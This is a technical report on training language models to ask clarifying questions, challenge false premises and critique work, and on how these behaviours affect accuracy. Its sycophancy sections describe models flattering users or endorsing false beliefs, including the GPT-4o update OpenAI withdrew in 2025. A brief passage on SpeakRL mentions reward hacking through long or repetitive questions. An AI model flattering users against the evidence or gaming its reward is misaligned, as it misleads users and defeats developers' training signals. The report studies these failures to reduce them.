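# Training language models to ask clarifying questions, challenge premises and critique, and what this does to accuracy

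## What the behaviours are, and why ordinary training discourages them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers make an AI assistant such as ChatGPT by training a language model further to reply to requests. Most of the time, the useful reply does what the user asked. But a request can leave out something the task depends on or rest on an error, and work the user submits can contain a mistake. The assistant may then do better to ask, correct, object or criticise. This report calls all four "challenges", whether they replace the answer or accompany it. Researchers have trained models to make each kind of challenge, and to argue against one another in front of a judge. It is still unclear how often the answers, and the people who rely on them, end up right as a result.

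In an invented conversation, a user asks an assistant for a short piece on the Great Wall of China. The assistant asks whether it is for children or adults. This is a clarifying question, which asks the user for information that the task needs and the request lacks. The user says the piece is for ten-year-olds and should explain why the Wall is the only human structure visible from the Moon. The assistant answers that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon with the naked eye. This is a premise correction, because the request contained a false premise, or untrue assumption. The user replies that it must be true because everyone they know says so. The assistant objects that a common belief can be wrong, and names the fallacy, an appeal to popularity. The user accepts this and pastes in a draft. The assistant points out that the first paragraph has the building start under the Ming dynasty, well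 over a thousand years too late, and that the ending works as it stands. This reply is a critique, a written account of what is wrong or right with a piece of work, and a model that writes critiques is called a critic.

These replies require different knowledge. To ask its question, the model has to recognise that the two audiences need different texts and that only the user knows which audience it is, but it needs no facts about the Wall. To correct the premise, it needs a fact and must also notice that the request assumes the opposite, since the user never asked whether the Wall is visible. To raise the objection, it must judge whether a reason supports a conclusion, which is separate from whether the conclusion is true (plenty of popular beliefs are correct). A critique probably requires the most, because the model needs a standard for that kind of work and must then find exactly where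 this piece falls short.

A challenge is warranted if something is missing or wrong. If the user had mentioned the ten-year-olds at the start, the assistant's opening question would have been unwarranted. Selectivity is how well a model limits its challenges, or its changes of answer, to the cases that warrant them.

### How developers train an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. The company starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and applies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on where the ratings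 come from.

Preference training uses comparisons between replies. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models from Meta, annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two sampled replies and marked how much better it was. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to rate new replies without a person. Using those ratings to train the language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant that needs less computation, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

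A program computes a verifiable reward by checking the answer against a known solution or a test, without relying on anyone's opinion. Such a reward can still teach a model to ask questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives the model its base score only if its final answer matches the known one. When the prompt lacks a necessary fact, the model fails if it answers immediately, so it has to ask to get the score. The reward also includes a bonus for keeping questions few and helpful, but only if the final answer is correct.

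In that system, a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, decides what counts as helpful. *SpeakRL* (2025) prints the instructions for such a judge, which tell it to output 1 for a clarifying question that is relevant, precise and specific, and 0 for a poor question or none. The instructions don't cover requests that were already clear. Used alone, a score like this never rewards a model for correctly not asking a question, so another part of the reward has to.

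Clarifying questions also need someone to answer them. Developers mostly use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part during training or testing. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an ambiguous question, the assistant's clarifying question and the answer this particular user wanted, and had it reply as that user. If the clarifying question missed the ambiguity, GPT-4 was supposed to abstain, and the assistant got no credit. The researchers also discarded replies that revealed the target answer.

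### Why raters prefer a plain answer

An annotator comparing two replies may see a finished answer next to a clarifying question. The question looks incomplete because its value lies in a later reply that the annotator never reads. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is why assistants guess. When given a question about "football", for example, both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini assumed one meaning of the word without checking. Annotators commonly judge replies without seeing what follows. Even in the multi-turn conversations of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, the preferences cover only the last assistant turn.

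Better evidence comes from tracking a model during training. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions of it during each stage. They then checked whether the model asked questions and acknowledged what it had been told at the same points where human helpers had done so in emotional-support chats. Supervised fine-tuning made no measurable difference. DPO steadily reduced agreement with the human helpers, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement. In the comparison data used for that DPO run, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, so impatient human raters cannot have caused that gap, but models trained on human comparisons also asked fewer questions and acknowledged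 less afterwards.

Chat logs suggest that assistants should not simply ask more questions, because the trouble seems to lie in when they ask them. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that assistants sought or gave clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. In their comparison data, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns. The difference was much larger in how often users corrected a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a human assistant, although the tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough. In the 2023 experiments, a prompt telling GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary produced some clarifying questions where there had been none, but their placement matched that of the human helpers worse than chance.

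Ordinary training discourages corrections and objections for a different reason, which is that raters like replies that agree with them. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which reply the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

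Newer work finds a still smaller effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with a valid claim, which is correct, from agreement when the user needed correcting. It takes the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracts the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Ties outnumbered both kinds of comparison. Much of the preference concerned valid claims, but on invalid moral or interpersonal claims the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who rates the replies, and under what instructions, clearly matters, so "people like flattery" is too crude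 a summary.

Replacing the raters with a model judge doesn't remove the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote judging criteria that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, a small Llama model trained on them agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. They chose these values because a judge applying them was likely to favour agreement, so the result shows that the problem can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is.

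### How optimisation enlarges a mild preference

A margin of a few points may sound harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why it need not be. In the standard model of reward learning, the chance that raters prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ depends on the difference in reward,

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

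Training then raises the reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. In the ideal case each reply's probability ends up as its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the total is one, where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $a$ be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse it. The change in that share is

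$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies, $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ the average over all replies. Sycophancy grows exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

Suppose, for illustration, that raters prefer the agreeing reply 55 times in 100, and that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. A model that starts out endorsing the false belief half the time does so 55% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$, 73% at $\beta = 5$ and 88% at $\beta = 10$. The raters' preference is the same in each case, but training optimises harder for it as $\beta$ rises. The size of the shift also depends on the factor $a(1-a)$. If the starting model is nearly certain of the facts, $a$ is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

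Variation in real rewards within each group complicates the condition. Under light optimisation, the average rewards determine the direction. Under heavy optimisation, a few very high-scoring replies can dominate $m_1$ or $m_0$ and even reverse the direction. The majority preference among raters does not by itself determine the direction, because the learned reward follows the average log-odds over pairs of agreeing and correcting replies. A few agreeing replies that lose overwhelmingly can therefore outweigh many that win narrowly.

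Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement when a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, so for most prompts the reward already favoured the truth. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more replies to choose from, the chosen reply was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts. The 64 agreeing replies per prompt came from a model instructed to be supportive, so their warm tone may have raised their scores as much as the agreement did. The reward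 models were also small by commercial standards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, but this fix is so far a theoretical result.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

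Before launch, offline tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used, so the trial could miss the same problems. The case fits the amplification argument well but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI describes its assessment as early and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal from the other changes.

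### Counting gains, losses and friction

If ordinary training produces too few challenges, the obvious remedy is to reward them, and the obvious risk is a model that challenges everything. Accuracy on its own can hide the cost. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that charges for interaction, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a high success rate and still earned a lower reward because its conversations ran long. A fair account therefore has to set the gains from warranted challenges against the damage from unwarranted ones and against friction, the time, effort, annoyance or delay that any challenge costs the user:

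$$\text{net value} = p\,h\,g - (1-p)\,f\,l - c\,\big[p\,h + (1-p)\,f\big]$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases that warrant a challenge, $h$ is the hit rate (how often the model challenges in those cases) and $f$ is the false-alarm rate (how often it challenges in the others). A hit adds $g$ to accuracy and a false alarm subtracts $l$. Every challenge also subtracts $c$ for friction, in the same units. Complying without a challenge scores zero.

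The net value depends heavily on the false-alarm rate $f$, as an invented example shows. Suppose one request in ten warrants a challenge, so $p = 0.10$, with $h = 0.9$, $g = 0.6$, $l = 0.5$ and no friction. Hits then add 0.054 to accuracy. At $f = 0.20$, false alarms subtract 0.090, so the net value is −0.036 and the model's answers are worse overall, even though it catches nine problems in ten. Break-even is at $f = 0.12$. At $f = 0.10$, the net value is +0.009, or nine more right answers per thousand requests, but friction equivalent to a 0.05 loss of accuracy per challenge would cancel that gain.

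The loss $l$ depends on the kind of challenge. A needless clarifying question mostly inconveniences the user, whereas a mistaken premise correction can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The share $p$ also varies, and in many test sets it is artificial (the section on false premises gives measured shares for real questions). On a test where half the items warrant a challenge, the model that lost 0.036 above would score +0.22 with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

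## Training a model to decide when to ask

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule for when a model should ask a question before answering. The model should ask when the expected gain in accuracy, $\delta$, is greater than the penalty for asking, $\alpha$, measured in the same units. The net-value formula adds up the results of these choices over many requests.

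Suppose a customer asks a shop assistant what size "that jacket" is, and two jackets hang in view. A guess is right half the time, so if one question would settle which jacket the customer means, $\delta$ is 50 percentage points and asking is worth almost any reasonable penalty. If the customer is looking straight at one of them, a guess might be right 98% of the time, so $\delta$ is at most two points and asking is a mistake when the penalty is five. If the assistant has no record of sizes, $\delta$ is zero, because no reply would help. The customer's wording is the same in all three cases, so to follow the rule a model has to estimate how much better it would do with the reply, not just spot ambiguous wording.

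Comparisons of single replies don't teach that estimate, so researchers have simulated the rest of the conversation.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed taking preference labels from simulated future turns. Their training questions have one or more accepted answers, collected from several annotators, and each answer stands for a different user who wants it. The model generates six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to every clarifying question according to the answer they want, and the model then answers them. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they want, and the direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in a DPO comparison, and the direct answer wins ties.

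If two users ask the earlier question about "football" but mean different sports, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. If both mean the same sport and the model knows the answer, answering and asking both score 1, and the tie goes to the direct answer. Under the rule, this tie-break amounts to a penalty for asking that is barely above zero, since any gain justifies a question.

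Asking had so little downside that always asking should have done well, and it did. The scores here are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's final answers and the accepted ones, and penalises both wrong and missing answers. A version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that never asked scored 24.8, while one that always asked, trained on the future-turn labels, scored 36.5. With ratings from an ordinary single-turn reward model in place of those labels, the always-asking version scored only 30.9, slightly below the 31.5 it had reached before any preference training. A version free to choose asked 57% of the time and scored 29.1.

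Always asking helped even on unambiguous questions, where it scored 42.9 against 31.2 for answering directly. Some of this gain may come from the simulated user having access to the target answer, since its reply can narrow the possibilities even without stating that answer. A real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give the same help.

The version that could choose whether to ask was only mildly selective. With Llama 2 as the base model, its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising questions it could already answer correctly, at 61.9% compared with 55.4%. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask or answer matched the human labels more often, at 59.0%, but using its decisions gave a slightly lower F1. The drop in F1 is small, but it fits the rule, under which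 an ambiguous question isn't worth clarifying if the model can't use the reply.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, start instead from conversations whose labels already give the right action, asking or answering, at each turn. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), works as follows:

1. The reply in the dataset becomes the preferred one. A stronger model writes a rejected reply that takes the opposite action, for example an answer where the dataset has a question.
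2. The model in training writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether that reply asks or answers. If it takes the wrong action, it becomes the new rejected reply.
3. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. A good final answer makes the whole exchange the new preferred example, and a bad one makes it the new rejected example.
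4. DPO then updates the model on the revised pair.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on Zephyr 7B, a small open model, with as few as 50 training conversations about company accounts. When a user asked for a firm's total liabilities, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning gave the 2019 figure without asking which year the user meant. The ACT model asked, learned that it was 2018 and gave the right number. They measured how well the models decided when to ask using macro F1, which weights asking and answering equally even if one is rare. The score was 69.0 with supervised fine-tuning and 82.2 with ACT. The score for answers given after a clarifying question rose from 43.5 to 57.2.

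Across all the conversations, though, the answer score rose only from 61.3 to 61.9, presumably because few of them needed a clarifying question. *Learning to clarify* (Chen and Sun, 2025), a later summary for Google, reports a relative improvement of up to 35.7% on this score. That figure compares ACT with a fine-tuned Gemini Pro, which scored 45.6, rather than with the same small model under supervised fine-tuning.

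When ACT was trained on pairs with randomly chosen actions, macro F1 fell to 63.2, so the contrast between asking and answering matters for the decision. Removing the simulated continuation hardly changed macro F1, at 81.4, but lowered the score after a question from 57.2 to 50.1, so the continuation seems mainly to teach the model how to use the reply. The result on a task that required database queries is consistent with this. With 100 training conversations, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning already chose the right action 97.2% of the time, but its final queries returned the right result in only 43.3% of cases, compared with 48.0% for ACT.

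### Putting a price on the question

ACT's labels fix the right action once and for all, although the same question may be welcome from someone at a desk and a nuisance to someone driving. Berant and colleagues therefore give the model the cost as part of its input. They also add a third option, which is to list answers for several interpretations. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\,n - \beta\,w,$$

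where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions, $w$ is the number of words in the final answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two prices. Listing several answers pays if the extra accuracy exceeds $\beta$ times the extra words.

Training uses self-play, in which one copy of a model plays the user and another plays the assistant. They hold many conversations about each question under different penalties, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 2 or 20, and the assistant may ask at most one clarifying question. For each penalty, the method selects the course of action, such as asking and then giving a single answer, with the highest average reward across all interpretations of the question. It uses the average because a guess can earn a high reward by luck. The assistant then learns to imitate the best conversations that followed that course, and the process repeats twice with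 the improved assistant.

On ambiguous trivia questions, this training gave Google's Gemma 2 9B an average reward of 6.6, compared with 1.3 when it always answered directly. Some of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, since fine-tuning on direct answers alone reached 3.6. On unambiguous questions, the model did barely better than with that simpler fine-tuning (31.4 against 31.0), and it still asked a clarifying question in 26% of conversations. Not all of these clarifying questions were mistakes, because one of the three penalty settings had no penalty for asking.

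The trained model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, even at penalties not used in training. Stating the penalty in a prompt was much less reliable. Untrained Gemma asked more clarifying questions on trivia when the penalty was higher, and so did the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from asking in 24% of conversations with no penalty to 50% at the highest penalty. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, dropping from 34% to 22%, but listed several answers so often that its reward on ambiguous questions was still negative. Even the trained model often failed to adjust correctly on individual questions. When raising the penalty $\alpha$ from 0 to 20 changed whether it should ask, it made the right change in 45% of cases on the trivia questions and 62% on the financial ones. Someone also has to set the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users to later work.

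*SpeakRL* does not penalize the model for asking questions. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to handle travel and restaurant bookings, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same prompt against their average. One part of the reward is for format. It gives full marks for including both private reasoning and a marked clarifying question, and partial credit for reasoning alone. The other part is a model judge's score for the question. The judge gives no credit when the model rightly doesn't ask, and neither part makes up for this by rewarding a completed booking.

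Task completion nevertheless rose from 25.63% to 46.17%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 20.14 points, although those two figures differ by 20.54. The average conversation also fell from 8.12 turns to 5.82. *SpeakRL* attributes this to early, well-aimed questions that make some later exchanges unnecessary. Since a conversation ends when the agent finishes the task or reaches 20 turns, the higher completion rate may explain part of the drop.

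This is good evidence that asking helps with requests of this kind, but weaker evidence for the particular reward. DPO reached 45.73% by contrasting successful conversations that included a question with failed ones that left it out, much as ACT does. The difference from *SpeakRL* is well within the variation between runs. The training and test data came from the same portion of a booking dataset, and all the training conversations needed clarification. *SpeakRL* warns of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task better. Here, the model could do this by asking long or repetitive questions.

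### Counting the questions each case needs

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) measures both needless and useful questions, using a test that fixes in advance how many questions each case requires. The test uses shopping dialogues from a public dataset in which a customer refers to an item on display. The model sees the conversation and a list of the items the customer could mean, with details such as brand, price and position but not colour. It can ask up to three questions, each about one attribute, and a scripted customer answers truthfully. The model gains 1 point for choosing the right item, loses 1 for choosing a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. Since a right choice scores 2 points more than a wrong one, a question improves the expected score if it raises the chance of being right by more than five percentage points.

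A program that knows the right item finds the number of questions needed by repeatedly asking about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates. Of the 2,483 test cases, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need all three, and a few of those still remain unresolved.

The method Khebour and Krishnaswamy call Natural Behavior asked many questions but was no more accurate than never asking. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, prompted only that it is a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer. Its accuracy was 0.782, while the same model scored 0.792 when instructed never to ask. Natural Behavior averaged 0.79 questions per case, which lowered its reward by 0.079. Together with the slightly lower accuracy, this left its reward at 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking.

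The model often asked at the wrong times, and most of its questions weren't clarifying questions. It asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. About 87% of its questions ruled out no candidate. In a separate set of development cases, 368 of its opening replies counted as questions, but 234 of these were offers or follow-ups, such as offering to add an item to the cart. Only six asked which item the customer meant. In one reply, the model assumed which jeans the customer meant, quoted their price and offered to add them to the cart. The scoring rules counted this as a question about price because it contained the word "price" and ended in a question mark.

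Those rules make the comparison somewhat harsh, and the model hadn't been told to identify an item. The result is still a reason not to count every question mark as clarification, but it isn't evidence that clarification fails. When a prompt told the same model to always ask one question before choosing, accuracy rose to 0.892 and reward to 0.684, even though more than two thirds of those questions were unnecessary.

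The researchers then trained the model in four ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the program's decisions on about 11,000 real cases and 18,600 synthetic ones. They added the synthetic cases because only 162 real training cases needed exactly three questions. The other three methods used reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned model and training only on the real cases. These were GRPO, ArCHer, which adds a second network to estimate the value of asking or answering at each turn, and the researchers' own method, BACE. BACE freezes the fine-tuned model and has it write both a question and an answer. It trains only a small chooser, which picks between them using a running list of the remaining candidates.

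All four learned almost perfectly whether to ask at least once. That was easy, because a clear case lists a single candidate and the length of the list gives the decision away. The differences appeared in cases that needed two or three questions:

| Method | Two needed: asked two | Two needed: asked two and chose correctly | Three needed: asked three | Three needed: asked three and chose correctly |
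|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.1% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 66.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 64.7% | 62.3% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 85.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO and ArCHer thus made the model worse at these cases than it was after the imitation training they started from. Their usual mistake was to stop asking too soon. In one case with eight possible jackets, the fine-tuned model and BACE asked about the brand, then whether the jacket was on the left or right, then whether it was at the top or bottom, and chose correctly. GRPO and ArCHer stopped after two questions, with two jackets left, and guessed wrong. Guessing between two jackets earns an average reward of 0, while asking one more question and then choosing correctly earns 0.9, so the penalty for asking can't justify stopping there.

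A more likely cause is that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it reinforces a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same conversation. Limited practice at asking multiple questions probably mattered too, since about 90% of the real training cases needed one question or none. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more.

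BACE did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. Their overall rewards were 0.940 and 0.938, and the gap in the last column is four cases out of 48. Reinforcement learning looked more useful when the imitation was weaker. A model fine-tuned on the real cases alone scored 0.908, and adding BACE, still without synthetic cases, raised this to 0.945, the best result in the study. Imitation also requires a program that supplies the right item at every step, whereas reinforcement learning requires only the result. Because imitation treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equal mistakes, changing the penalty for asking doesn't change the trained model's decisions.

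### Always asking and never asking

Whether always asking counts as a failure depends on the penalty for each question. In the shopping test, asking exactly once in every case scored higher than never asking when the penalty was 0.1. The two would have tied at 0.2, and never asking would have scored higher at any larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues' always-asking model scored best on a measure that had no penalty for the extra turn. A reward such as *SpeakRL*'s also encourages a model to always ask, and a test made up only of ambiguous requests won't reveal the problem.

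A model that never asks can still score high on accuracy if most turns call for an answer. On a reading-comprehension task, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs that didn't deliberately contrast asking with answering. After training on 250 conversations, it chose the right action 88.0% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 46.8. A model that never asked would get the same two scores if 88% of turns called for an answer. ACT, Chen and colleagues' own method, was only slightly better at deciding when to ask, with a macro F1 of 53.3, although its final answers were closer to the correct ones. They acknowledge that ACT assumes objective labels for when to clarify, which noisy conversation data may not provide.

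Training can also make a model swing between asking and answering. In one short BACE run, the chooser's estimates of the value of asking and of answering became nearly equal, so small updates reversed its decisions. It asked in none of the ambiguous situations after the third round of training, in 84% after the fifth and in none again after the sixth. GRPO's averages on the development cases imply that one of its five runs never asked when it should have. This is hard to reconcile with the test cases, where every run asked. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that a method has taught a model when to ask.

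### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives less controlled evidence from real use, covering 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, an agent that carries out software tasks in several steps. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, how often it stopped on its own also increased faster than how often users interrupted it.

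That pattern fits the ask-or-answer rule if harder tasks leave more unclear, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But a higher rate of asking doesn't show that the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected the figures.

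Many of the stops also had little to do with unclear requests. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Of the stops in that sample, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to obtain credentials or access, and 11% to seek approval.

Users who were new to the tool interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. Their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude perhaps should have asked a question in some of these cases, but the category includes both information Claude lacked and mistakes it made.

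## Training a model to ask for the right information

Many requests lack several pieces of information, so a model that has decided to ask must also choose what to ask about. Suppose a bug report says only "the program crashes when I save". A coding agent might fix the fault 20% of the time from that sentence alone, and 50% of the time with the error message. If nine users in ten could paste the message in, asking for it would raise the average success rate by about 27 percentage points. Everyone can name their operating system, but knowing it might raise the success rate only to 22%, a gain of two points. Knowing which internal function corrupts the file might raise it to 80%, but if only one user in fifty knows, asking would add just over one point on average.

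A question's value therefore depends on how much the answer would change the result and on whether the user can supply it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write this value as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the user's reply, $y$ the assistant's output and $U(y)$ how good that output is for this user. The first term is the expected quality of the best output after the reply, and the second is the best the assistant can expect without asking. The difference is the gain $\delta$ from the ask-or-answer rule, worked out separately for each possible question. It also depends on the user's purpose. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture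 catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food.

A model can't calculate this value exactly because it doesn't know how the user would reply. Researchers instead train it with rewards that approximate the value, and the approximations differ considerably.

### Measuring which gaps matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how missing information affects software repairs, then used the results to train a model. They started with SWE-Bench Verified, which contains 500 real problem reports, or issues, from open-source projects and tests that check whether a fix works. They used experts' notes on 112 vague issues to identify six kinds of missing information: the error, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, the steps to reproduce the fault, the software version or environment, and outside references such as documentation. GPT-5 then rewrote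 each of the 500 issues three times, leaving out different kinds of information each time. A coding agent succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% when it saw the full issues.

To estimate how much each kind mattered, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors whose effects overlap. For kind $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ kinds, the value is

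$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the success that a statistical model predicts when the agent has only the kinds in $S$. The formula averages what $i$ adds over every order in which the agent could receive the information. Suppose the predicted success is 20% with neither an error message nor a version number, 40% with the message, 25% with the version and 55% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The version adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. Together they account for the whole 35-point difference.

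Error information had the largest average value in the real data, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and outside references at 0.036. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend rather than an established ranking. They also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but their table and text give conflicting figures. In the table, 65% of the vague issues lacked error information and 33% lacked expected behaviour, while in the text these percentages are reversed. If the table is right, the most valuable kind of information is also the one most often missing, which makes their argument much weaker.

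The researchers also measured answerability, using GPT-5 to compare each question with the shortened issue and the original. A question was answerable if only the original contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already did, and unanswerable if neither did. For example, "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) was answerable, while "What is the middleware execution order?" was unanswerable because it concerns the program's internal workings. Answerable questions were slightly more likely to be requests for something concrete, such as an exact value, a small example or an action the user could perform.

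As models asked more questions, the success rate levelled off and the share of questions that were answerable fell. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless, because models may ask more about the hardest issues. But it does suggest that rewarding models for the number of questions they ask would be a poor choice.

### A staged reward for questions

The most direct reward would be whether the coding agent fixed the fault after hearing the answers. Running the agent, for up to 30 steps, after every set of questions would have cost too much, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues used their measurements as a substitute. They trained CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B that writes all its questions before the coding agent starts. It first learned from 3,000 examples through supervised fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning with GRPO. A model judge scored each set of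 questions in four stages:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the original, full issue answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the information requested, using weights from the Shapley analysis that range from 0.340 for error information to 0.065 for outside references.

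The final reward is the average of the four scores. If a set scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages, it scores zero in the later ones. This order makes some reward hacking harder. If an issue says that a build failed with exit code 1, asking for the exit code would get full marks for answerability, but the non-redundancy check penalizes it. The diversity check discourages the model from asking the same safe question, such as which version the user has, about every issue.

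The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent throughout:

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5 but asked 41% fewer questions, so its gain is in efficiency. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say it recovered 88% of the performance on fully specified issues, but that figure includes issues the agent could solve without asking. CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2 points).

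The improvement seems to come mainly from what the model asked about. About 26% of CLARITI's questions sought error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting system. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. Even so, the full issue provided new information in response to only slightly more than a third of CLARITI's questions.

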